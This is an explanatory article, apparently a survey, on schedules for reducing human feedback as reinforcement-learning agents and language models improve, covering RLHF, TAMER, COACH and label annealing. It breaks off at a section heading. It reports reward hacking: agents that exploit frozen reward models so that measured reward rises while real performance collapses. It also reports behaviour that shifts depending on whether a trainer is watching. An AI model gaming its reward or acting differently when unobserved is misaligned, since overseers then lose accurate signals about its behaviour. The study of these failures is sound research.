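# Schedules for withdrawing human feedback as a model becomes more competent

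## What it means to withdraw human feedback

Withdrawing human feedback means reducing its rate, share or scope during training, according to a plan. Human feedback is any judgement a person supplies during training: a rating, a comparison, a correction, or a block that stops an action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Engineers use it when a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a backflip by a simulated robot or a helpful answer to a question. Collecting feedback takes time and money, so many training methods start with a lot of it and then cut back.

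### From comparisons to a reward

The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions or writes answers, and training improves it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment returns a number (points in a video game, say), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Many tasks have no such number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built one from human choices.

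Their system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy played Atari games or moved simulated robots, and trained to increase the reward predicted by a separate neural network, the reward model. In the second, contractors compared pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. In the third, the reward model trained to predict the contractors' answers. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest. The policies needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having people score all of it would have been too expensive, so RLHF already uses human feedback sparingly before anyone plans to withdraw it.

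The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. The reward model gives each behaviour a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For a clip, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over its length. For a language model's answer, it is usually one number for the whole text. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, in which case training adjusts the scores more strongly and in the opposite direction. Christiano and colleagues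 also assumed that contractors answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This caps the predicted probability at 95%.

The same method is used to train chatbots. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human comparisons of its answers, and optimise the language model against that reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction-following, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In the last step the reward model scores the answers, so people need not compare them.

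A language model enters the last step with many abilities that a careless pursuit of reward could ruin. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. To compute it, one samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, a new style of answer that adds 0.5 to the average reward and 4 to the KL divergence raises the objective by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so training favours it. With β at 0.2, the same style lowers the objective by 0.3, so the policy does not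 adopt it. Lambert calls the divergence available to researchers a "KL budget".

### Four kinds of withdrawal

The mildest kind is to ask for fewer labels per step of training. People still make every judgement that enters the data, but they make fewer as the policy improves, a practice known as label annealing. A recent example is *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), whose schedule gathers feedback often at first and less often later. Early labels keep the reward model's random starting values from sending the agent off in a useless direction. Longer gaps later on give the agent time to adapt to each new version of the reward model, which makes the next clips more informative. (The teacher in those experiments was a program simulating human choices, so the schedule saved nobody any work.)

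Another kind of withdrawal replaces the person with a trained imitator. The person scores, advises or blocks for a while, a second model learns to copy those responses, and the copy then works alone. *CueLearner* (2025), a robotics paper, recommends this as more scalable than direct human input because the imitator can generalise to situations the person never saw. Nobody can tell from the original recordings alone whether it generalises correctly.

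Developers can also replace human labels with AI feedback or verifiable rewards. AI feedback consists of another language model's judgements. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a response with the known answer to a mathematics problem or running a program's tests. Both methods still involve people, who write the judging model's instructions and the tests.

Finally, in self-training, the model's own outputs or verdicts supply the reward. This goes furthest, because the policy may fail to notice its own mistakes when it grades itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) places methods on a five-level ladder according to which parts of training still need a continuing human supply. The ladder covers only supervision during learning, not the human knowledge already present in the pretrained model, the reference answers and the tools.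 Methods described as using "no human labels" can therefore still rely on human input, and the survey states that human intent remains at every level.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the large commercial developers have gone along any of these routes. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### Labels, control and the final examination

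All four kinds concern what enters the training data. In robotics, a person often also watches the machine and takes over when it is about to go wrong. A takeover immediately changes what the machine does, and the recording of it may also serve as training data. When people stop labeling, the reward model stops improving, but when they stop watching, nobody is there to prevent accidents such as a robot arm hitting a table.

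The case for giving up control is practical. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes constant vigilance as a "human bottleneck" because operators tire, react late and are expensive, which limits how long training can run. The paper's system tries to keep the corrections without the operator. A team could also keep an operator ready to press the stop button long after it has stopped asking for ratings, so the two decisions should be justified separately.

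Neither decision ends human evaluation of the finished model. A developer can train on automatic rewards alone and still pay people to evaluate the model before release. On open-ended tasks there may be no good alternative. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, found human evaluation the best way to assess models. Human evaluation is also hard to repeat, because the original experts move on and new evaluators give somewhat different numbers. If developers keep this final evaluation, they have at least some chance of finding a failure caused by withdrawing feedback during training.

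### Why developers withdraw it

The most obvious reason to withdraw human feedback is money. According to Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Both human and AI labels are cheaper for simple tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost $0.083, about 80 times as much as one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which cost about $0.001. The initial price of human labels can also understate their full cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers had to work out what the word "they" referred to. Their labels initially cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the cost rose to $93.33 per 100 after the researchers discarded unreliable workers' answers.

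The price gap between human and model labels varies with the model and the work. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated that labelling one example with GPT-5.2 Pro, a premium model, cost about $0.36, close to the £0.41 cost of three crowdworkers' answers. A self-hosted model cost at most a quarter of a cent per example. Human labels cost much more when the work needs professional knowledge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys to help train models, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, a comparison that takes an attorney fifteen minutes to read costs $100.

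Human feedback also causes delays, more from organising the work than from the judging itself. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, people needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or about a minute each, while language models took seconds to minutes per item, though models can work around the clock and people work only about eight hours a day. According to Lambert, a small contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, with more of the data discarded from the early batches. The policy may have changed a good deal by the time the last batch arrives.

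People can no longer judge some tasks well. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* points out that human annotators make mistakes on material that is complex or beyond their expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds the case of an agent that acts faster than anyone can review. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that writes a billion lines of complicated code. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, made the general point that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*).

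This last reason differs from the other two because it removes the developer's usual way of checking a substitute for human feedback. When the problem is price or delay, the developer can test the substitute against people on a sample and see how often the two agree. But that agreement proves little if people cannot judge the task. One response is to split the task into pieces that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) accepts that this helps whenever the pieces are easier than the whole, but expects that experts will still disagree about some pieces, and leaves open how much the approach would help with alignment research.

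### Labels from an earlier policy

Competence is the usual justification for withdrawing human feedback, but it also makes the old labels less relevant. For example, while a simulated robot is learning to walk and mostly falls over, contractors compare early falls with late ones, and the reward model learns that staying upright is good. Some weeks later the robot can run. It now matters whether it runs smoothly or lurches in a way that would wreck a real machine, but no contractor has ever compared two runs. The formula still returns a number. If the reward model happens to give the lurching run a 6 and an old stumble a 1, the formula predicts a more than 99% chance that a human would prefer the lurching run.

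As the policy changes, so do the situations or outputs that a reward model or overseer must judge. This is called distribution shift. Practitioners therefore try to collect comparisons on answers from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert explains that different models have different patterns in their outputs and that labels for one transfer imperfectly to another. A KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near the outputs that people judged. It also keeps the policy near its original ability, so a developer who wants large improvements has to loosen the penalty.

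Reinforcement learning makes distribution shift more harmful because it searches for high scores, and it reinforces an output that the reward model overrates as strongly as one that deserves the same score. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score. Typically, real quality improves for a time and then declines while the measured reward keeps rising. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, because a policy that hacks its reward may score well on new prompts too. More testing with the same reward model will not expose the fault, because the score itself is wrong. New human judgements might expose it, if developers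 still collect them.

Reward hacking can occur without distribution shift. If contractors prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the reward model will learn that preference, and new labels from the same contractors will strengthen it. Machine labels can replace human ones, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes them as sometimes brittle or exploitable. Whether more human feedback helps depends on what is wrong with the reward model. Recent human comparisons can help if it has fallen behind its policy, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting them throughout training kept the agent from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. However, these comparisons cannot correct a bias shared by the people who make them.

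Any schedule for withdrawing human feedback raises four questions. The first is whether the developers withdrew some of the labels, all of them, or a person's power to intervene. The second is what signal they used to justify the withdrawal, such as a measured gain in competence, agreement between a person and the substitute, or just a count of training steps. The third is what failed afterwards, and whether the measured reward showed any sign of it. The fourth is what repaired the failure, such as newer labels, a tighter limit on the policy, or the return of the person.

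## Trainers who reward less as the agent improves

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments compared recorded clips. In an older approach, a person watches the agent act and rewards or punishes it immediately, much as one trains a dog. Trainers tend to give less feedback once the agent behaves well, so nobody needs to plan a withdrawal, but the agent has to learn from less feedback as it improves.

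An early example is Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave it nine possible actions, such as introducing two users or staying silent, and let users reward or punish it. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users gave feedback 3,171 times. Cobot learned what its keenest trainers wanted, even though the average reward fell over those months, which would normally mean that training had failed. One user, who gave feedback 594 times, strongly preferred a word game called a "roll call", and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose roll calls 99% of the time.

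Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Users grow bored with actions that once amused them, and satisfied users stop giving feedback. The average reward falls in both cases, but the agent should change its behaviour only in the first.

A simple learner that treats praise as ordinary reward counts each silent step as a reward of zero, even when the trainer is silent because the agent is doing well. Suppose it values a good habit at 1 and the best alternative at 0.5, and each step moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward the latest reward. One silent step lowers the habit's value to 0.8. Four lower it to 0.41, which is below the alternative, so the agent abandons a habit that its trainer was happy with.

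### Predicting the trainer's reward

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids this by ignoring moments when the trainer gives no feedback. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) treats each press of a reward or punishment key as a label for what the agent had just done. A reward model, Ĥ(s, a), learns to predict the trainer's signal for taking action a in situation s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does, because the trainer has presumably already considered where the action leads.

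When a signal h arrives, the algorithm computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and moves the prediction towards h. When no signal arrives, it skips the update, since the trainer "may not be paying attention" or may have quit, satisfied with the result. In one of the two test tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond, so the algorithm spread each signal over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

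The other task was Tetris, with nine trainers. By the third game their agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while several of the strongest automatic methods had learned nothing after a hundred games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further, so they decided for themselves when to withdraw. Most of the policies stayed fixed after that, and performance neither collapsed nor improved. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, far more than the trainers were able to teach their agents to clear.

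### Fading out the trained reward model

An agent can exceed that limit if the task supplies its own reward. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) used reward models that people had already finished training to guide SARSA(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SARSA(λ) estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. In the task, Mountain Car, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Each time step subtracts one point, so a faster climb scores higher.

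The experiment compared eight ways of using the reward model over 500 episodes. Three of them gradually reduced the model's influence by multiplying a weight by 0.98 after every episode. This halves the influence about every 34 episodes, leaving 13% after 100 and almost none by the end. The influence was reduced because human judgements are informative but flawed, while the environment's reward defines the task. If the human influence never faded, the agent might settle on what the trainer liked instead of the fastest climb.

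The three annealed methods were the only ones to earn more total reward than SARSA(λ) alone under both starting conditions tested. Several combinations also ended up performing better than SARSA(λ) given twice as much training. Knox and Stone observed that removing the human influence slowly and smoothly was associated with good performance. But the methods also differed in what the reward model changed, and none was tested both with and without the decay, so the comparison cannot show how much the decay contributed.

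A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), retested the four most successful methods on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In the table, β is the weight on the human influence.

| Method | What the reward model does | Does β shrink? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ to the environment's reward | Yes | Helped on Mountain Car; no significant effect on cart pole |
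| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ to Q, both in choosing actions and in learning | No | Helped on both tasks, but less than the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ to Q only in choosing actions | Yes | Beat both SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone on both tasks |
| Control sharing | Chooses the action itself with probability β | Yes | Beat both SARSA(λ) alone and TAMER alone on both tasks |

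The two best methods let the human influence what the agent tries but not what it learns from the outcome. This makes human feedback easier to withdraw, because the agent still has accurate estimates of the environment's reward when the influence fades. Reward shaping, in contrast, mixes the trainer's opinions into those estimates.

The same paper replaced the fixed schedule with one that responds to the trainer's activity. The trainer's influence rises in the kinds of situation where they have recently trained the agent and decays when they stop, so they can step in at any time. Agents trained this way scored higher than SARSA(λ) alone, but the result is suggestive at best because each condition had only three runs and one of the authors was the trainer. The trainer's influence also depends on how recently they trained the agent, not on how well it performs, so it decays just as fast if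 they stop too early as if they stop at the right time.

### Praise depends on what the agent did before

In TAMER's reward model, an action earns roughly the same signal whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that this assumption was wrong, because trainers would probably raise their standards as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the idea with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The workers scored every move on a slider from −50 to 50.

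Each worker watched three runs, and the dog followed a script whatever feedback it received. In the first two runs, some workers saw the dog walk straight through the forbidden cells, some saw it take a mediocre route that avoided those cells but was longer than necessary, and some saw it take the best route. In the third run, every worker saw the mediocre route. On average, its first step earned praise from workers who had seen the bad behaviour (9.8) and blame from those who had seen the mediocre route (−18.3) or the best one (−10.8).

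Earlier researchers had often noticed that trainers reward less over time, but fatigue could explain that just as well as rising standards. But fatigue does not explain why people would punish a move that others reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe a sensible strategy they call "diminishing returns", in which the trainer gradually reduces praise for a good action as the agent adopts it. Manuals for professional behaviour trainers also recommend this. It saves effort and removes the need for a sharp line between training and use, because the trainer has less and less to do.

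### Reading feedback as advantage

An agent can benefit from this strategy only if its algorithm interprets the feedback correctly. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is close to the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q values of the actions available in situation s, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

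Suppose a policy has two actions, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. If it chooses the good action with probability p, its expected value is V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The good action has an advantage of 1 − p and the bad one has an advantage of −p.

| Probability of the good action | Advantage of the good action | Advantage of the bad action | Average size of feedback per step |
|---|---|---|---|
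| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.02 |

As the good action becomes habitual, the praise it deserves falls towards zero, though the action is worth as much as ever. The trainer's total output, regardless of sign, falls about 25-fold (last column), but the penalty for a mistake nearly doubles. A trainer who follows this pattern can stop praising but has to keep watching, because a policy that is right 99% of the time still makes a mistake about every hundred steps, and each one calls for a strong response.

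MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) algorithm on this reading. It multiplies the trainer's signal by the change in the policy that would make the recent action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and a signal of zero changes nothing. An agent trained with COACH keeps the good behavior it has learned when the trainer stops giving feedback.

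TAMER also leaves its model unchanged when the trainer is silent, but it can unlearn a behaviour before then, when praise becomes weak. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it started moving forward. The reward model had learned to predict a large total reward for staying, so one small reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving. With COACH, any positive reward strengthens the behaviour.

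The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that required combining earlier lessons, partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned. The trials were more demonstrations than measurements, and the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used diminishing returns, a strategy that suits COACH.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared algorithms more systematically in simulation. They ran Q-learning (another standard reinforcement learning algorithm), a simplified TAMER and COACH 99 times each under three kinds of artificial feedback in a small grid. With feedback equal to the advantage, COACH did best, and in 29% of runs TAMER never reached the goal in 100 episodes. With a fixed bonus for each correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while Q-learning did badly because it learned to avoid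 finishing so that it could collect more bonuses. With sparse rewards for the task itself, Q-learning did best. Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it assumes, so the choice between them depends on how people actually give feedback.

The dog experiment only partly supports this. It shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but the scores do not match the advantage closely. If a dog always takes the mediocre route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but workers who had seen this pattern gave an average score of −18.3. They punished the dog at least as harshly as workers who had watched it get worse. Workers who saw no change seem to have compared the dog with the best route they knew as well as with its own past. An algorithm that treats such scores as pure advantage would weaken behaviour that had stayed the same.

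COACH also had a mathematical flaw. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that the original algorithm can settle on a suboptimal policy because it gives late steps in an episode the same weight as early ones. If the task discounts future rewards by 10% per step, the tenth step should count for about 35% as much as the start. Their variant, E-COACH, applies the discount. They proved that it converges whether trainers give rewards, right-or-wrong signals or advantages, assuming trainers use one of these schemes consistently.

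### When the trainer has left

Trainers may stop giving feedback because they are satisfied, tired or no longer there. TAMER and COACH leave the agent's behavior unchanged in all three cases. This is right when the trainer is satisfied but risky otherwise, because neither algorithm can correct the agent's remaining mistakes without feedback. The experiments mostly avoided this problem by using attentive trainers, short sessions and simple tasks in which mistakes were easy to see.

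None of them tested an agent that could gain by misbehaving while nobody watched, either. Cobot came closest, since its behaviour shifted towards a dedicated trainer's preferences when that person entered the room and shifted back when they left. Its designers intended this, because they wanted Cobot to please whoever was present. This would be a serious fault in a system whose trainer expected good behaviour to continue after they left.

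More recently, Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who each gave live scores for five or ten minutes in three simulated games before a reward model took over. They found that the same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, and attributed this to rising expectations. In their account, trainers first reward exploration and later want results. Inattention would also scatter the scores, and their plots do not separate the two explanations. A reward model fitted to all the scores at once has to average over these changes.

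The method compares only behaviour from the same five seconds or so, when the trainer's standard has had little time to change. Ten scores from one window yield 45 pairs, and pairs with nearly equal scores count as ties. The reward model learns from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the trainer can become stricter overall without harm as long as the order within each window is right. In all three games this worked better than predicting the raw scores, and a version that pooled many trainers' judgements outperformed rewards designed by experts. But the trainer stopped after a fixed time, whatever the agent's level of skill, and from then on the policy trained against a frozen reward model that had learned from only the first few minutes of the agent's behaviour.

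## Falling rates of human comparisons in Atari and simulated robots

Ji and Chen's trainers stopped after a few minutes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors kept comparing clips throughout training, but at a falling rate. Christiano and colleagues called this "label annealing". The rate depended only on how many steps the policy had trained for, not on its performance.

### The two schedules

Each run began with a batch of comparisons between clips of an untrained policy moving at random. For simulated robots, this batch made up a quarter of the total, or 175 of the usual 700 comparisons. For Atari games it was 500 of 5,500. After that, the labelling rate at step T was proportional to

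simulated robots: 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

Atari: 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

Both formulas start at 1, the full rate. The robot schedule falls to half after 2 million steps and to a third after 4 million. The Atari schedule takes two and a half times as long to reach the same rates. Late in training, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the rate.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to balance having a good reward model from the start, because the policy begins training on its scores immediately, with adapting it later, when the agent reaches situations that no contractor has judged. On Atari they also trained the reward model on the first batch before the policy began to learn, in case the policy learned something from an untrained reward model that it could not unlearn. This reasoning supports collecting some labels early and some late, but it does not favor this particular curve,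 and the researchers did not compare it with a constant rate.

The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would have enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it no longer used the earliest 2,500, which included every comparison of the untrained policy. The late labels, though few, therefore had more influence than if the model had trained on all 5,500.

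The schedule was only approximate with real people, because contractors signed up for time slots and worked at uneven rates. Progress on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven labelling also hurt the Atari results by concentrating the comparisons on a narrow range of situations.

### What the comparisons achieved

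The experiments compared human labels with synthetic ones from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the eight robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On most tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because contractors were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

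Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the policy matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and SpaceInvaders it improved a lot but did not match it. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But on the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy outperformed one trained on the game's own score. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

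The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. The researchers taught Hopper to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour.

Labels were cheap enough that saving them was not urgent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Annealing moved labels from later in training to earlier, but it did not reduce their total cost because the number of labels was chosen in advance.

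### All the comparisons at the start

One test in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used the most extreme form of a falling rate, collecting every comparison at the beginning of training. The reward model then stayed frozen while the policy improved. The labels were synthetic and free of mistakes, so labeling errors could not have caused any failure.

The policies did poorly. Christiano and colleagues blamed distribution shift. They said the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, where a player scores by knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. Their rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

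An agent new to Pong mostly misses the ball, so early clips probably show many lost points and few won. A reward model can learn from these clips that missing is bad without learning much about scoring. This helps while the agent still misses, but once it can return every ball, it needs to be rewarded for attacking. A few comparisons between a long rally and a winning shot would teach the reward model to do that.

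Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback during reinforcement learning rather than only before it. The test supports this, but it compares a falling rate of labels only with having no labels late in training. A constant rate might have prevented the endless rallies just as well.

### Cutting the number of labels

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) applied the Atari schedule to nine games and varied the number of labels. The full version used 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 more over 50 million steps, which is about nine hours of work at 750 labels an hour. The reduced versions used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, with the initial and later labels cut in the same proportion. Most of the labels were synthetic, but contractors also labelled some of the runs with 6,800 and 3,400 labels.

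Three of the games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard because an agent that explores at random rarely scores points. Ibarz and colleagues therefore began by training the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. Adding comparisons improved on imitation alone in eight of the nine games, and in six of those even with the smallest budget. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

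How much the extra labels helped depended on the game. Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert improved with more labels when the agent also had recordings. Pong needed very few synthetic labels. Without recordings, halving the full label budget lowered the average score on Breakout from 100 to 40 but raised it on Q\*bert from 5,800 to 7,800. Each condition had three runs, so some of this variation is probably noise, but no single number of labels was a safe stopping point across the games.

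Ibarz and colleagues also tried gradually phasing out the part of training that favoured the expert's actions. This helped on Enduro, where the expert had played badly, but performance on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the expert's influence faded.

### Where 6,300 labels fall

The effect of the schedule is easiest to see by adding up the labels. If the rate is proportional to 5 / (T + 5), with T in millions of steps, the running total is proportional to the natural logarithm of 1 + T/5. For 6,300 labels over 50 million steps, this gives

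labels by step T = 6,300 × ln(1 + T/5) / ln(11)

The table compares this with an even schedule that has the same total. It leaves out the initial 500.

| Training steps | Labels, falling rate | Share of total | Labels, even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 million | 1,821 | 29% | 630 |
| 5–10 million | 1,065 | 17% | 630 |
| 10–20 million | 1,342 | 21% | 1,260 |
| 20–30 million | 884 | 14% | 1,260 |
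| 30–40 million | 660 | 10% | 1,260 |
| 40–45 million | 277 | 4% | 630 |
| 45–50 million | 250 | 4% | 630 |

Half the labels arrive in the first 11.6 million steps, less than a quarter of the run. The final rate is 5 / (50 + 5), or one eleventh, of the initial rate. From about 16 million steps onwards, people answer questions less often than they would under the even schedule.

The total number of labels grows logarithmically with training steps, so labelling slows but never stops. Extending the run from 50 million to 100 million steps would take about 1,700 more labels, an increase of 27% for twice the training. A run of 500 million steps would need a little over 12,000 labels, less than double the original number for ten times the training. This makes annealing attractive for long runs, but each label has to cover more of the policy's experience as training continues.

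Collecting fewer comparisons also makes new faults harder to catch. Ibarz and colleagues divided training into 500 rounds of 100,000 steps and picked clips at random after each round. The formula gives about 52 comparisons, or 104 clips, in the first round and about five comparisons, or ten clips, in the last. Suppose the policy learns a way to cheat and spends 5% of its time on it. About five clips per round would show the cheating early in training, but only about one every two rounds would at the end.

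Real annotators added a delay because they labeled clips only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. An exploit could run for more than a million steps before anyone saw it. Ibarz and colleagues also kept all the old labels instead of only the latest 3,000, so the 250 labels from the last 5 million steps made up less than 4% of the reward model's final training data.

### Training against a frozen reward model

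To find out how much the late labels mattered, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best full-schedule run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent did much worse. It found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. A developer who watched only the predicted reward would have thought training was going well.

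Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of these loopholes to timing. The reward models matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so they could give reward at slightly the wrong moment. If a reward model gives reward just before the agent picks up a key, for example, the agent could collect it repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away. When labelling continues, this behaviour appears in the clips as soon as it becomes common, and people can mark it as worse.

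Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. With live labels, performance still sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but continued labelling kept these exploits from lasting.

The test differs from an ordinary withdrawal in one important way. If a developer stops collecting labels halfway through a run, the existing policy carries on from behaviour that people have recently judged. The new agents started from scratch and could take a different route through the game, into situations that the original agent had never visited and where nobody had corrected the reward model. The collapse shows that a reward model that worked for one agent can fail badly with another. It does not show how long the original agent could have continued safely without new labels. (Work on language models has since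 examined frozen reward models more directly.)

Continued labelling also did not correct faults that the labels had caused. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalised the agent for dying, although the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit after the restart. Ibarz and colleagues class these as disagreements between the labellers and the game.

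### Even, falling and rising schedules

Three years later, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested three schedules with the same total number of comparisons. One spread them evenly over the feedback sessions, one started with twice as many per session as the even schedule and decreased, and one started with half as many and increased. *B-Pref* is a benchmark with four simulated tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. The schedule test used a perfect simulated teacher and the PEBBLE algorithm, with ten runs per condition.

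Lee and colleagues found "no big gain" from the falling or rising schedules in most of the tasks and described both as less effective than the even schedule. They presented the results as learning curves and gave no figure for the difference. They also did not say how many comparisons this test used, though elsewhere in the benchmark they used 500 to 2,000 for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the two arm tasks. The result gives reason to doubt that a falling schedule helps in general, but does not show that an even one is much better.

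PEBBLE may also need early labels less than the Atari systems did. Its policy practises varied behaviour before the first comparison, so the teacher does not have to judge random movements. PEBBLE also rescores all the agent's past experience after each update of the reward model, so a late correction can still change what the agent learns from its early attempts.

Lee and colleagues' falling schedule also differed from the earlier ones. Their formula uses the length of an episode where the earlier formulas used a constant of 2 million or 5 million steps. Taken literally, this would make the rate fall far more steeply, so a poor result for their schedule does not rule out that a gentler one would work.

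An even schedule can also end human feedback completely before training is over. With PEBBLE on the two-legged walker, feedback sessions came every 20,000 steps and each used a tenth of the comparison budget, so the budget ran out after about 200,000 steps. If training continued after that, the policy was optimizing a frozen reward model. Under the Atari schedule, comparisons become less frequent late in training but continue until the end.

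### Late comparisons are harder for people

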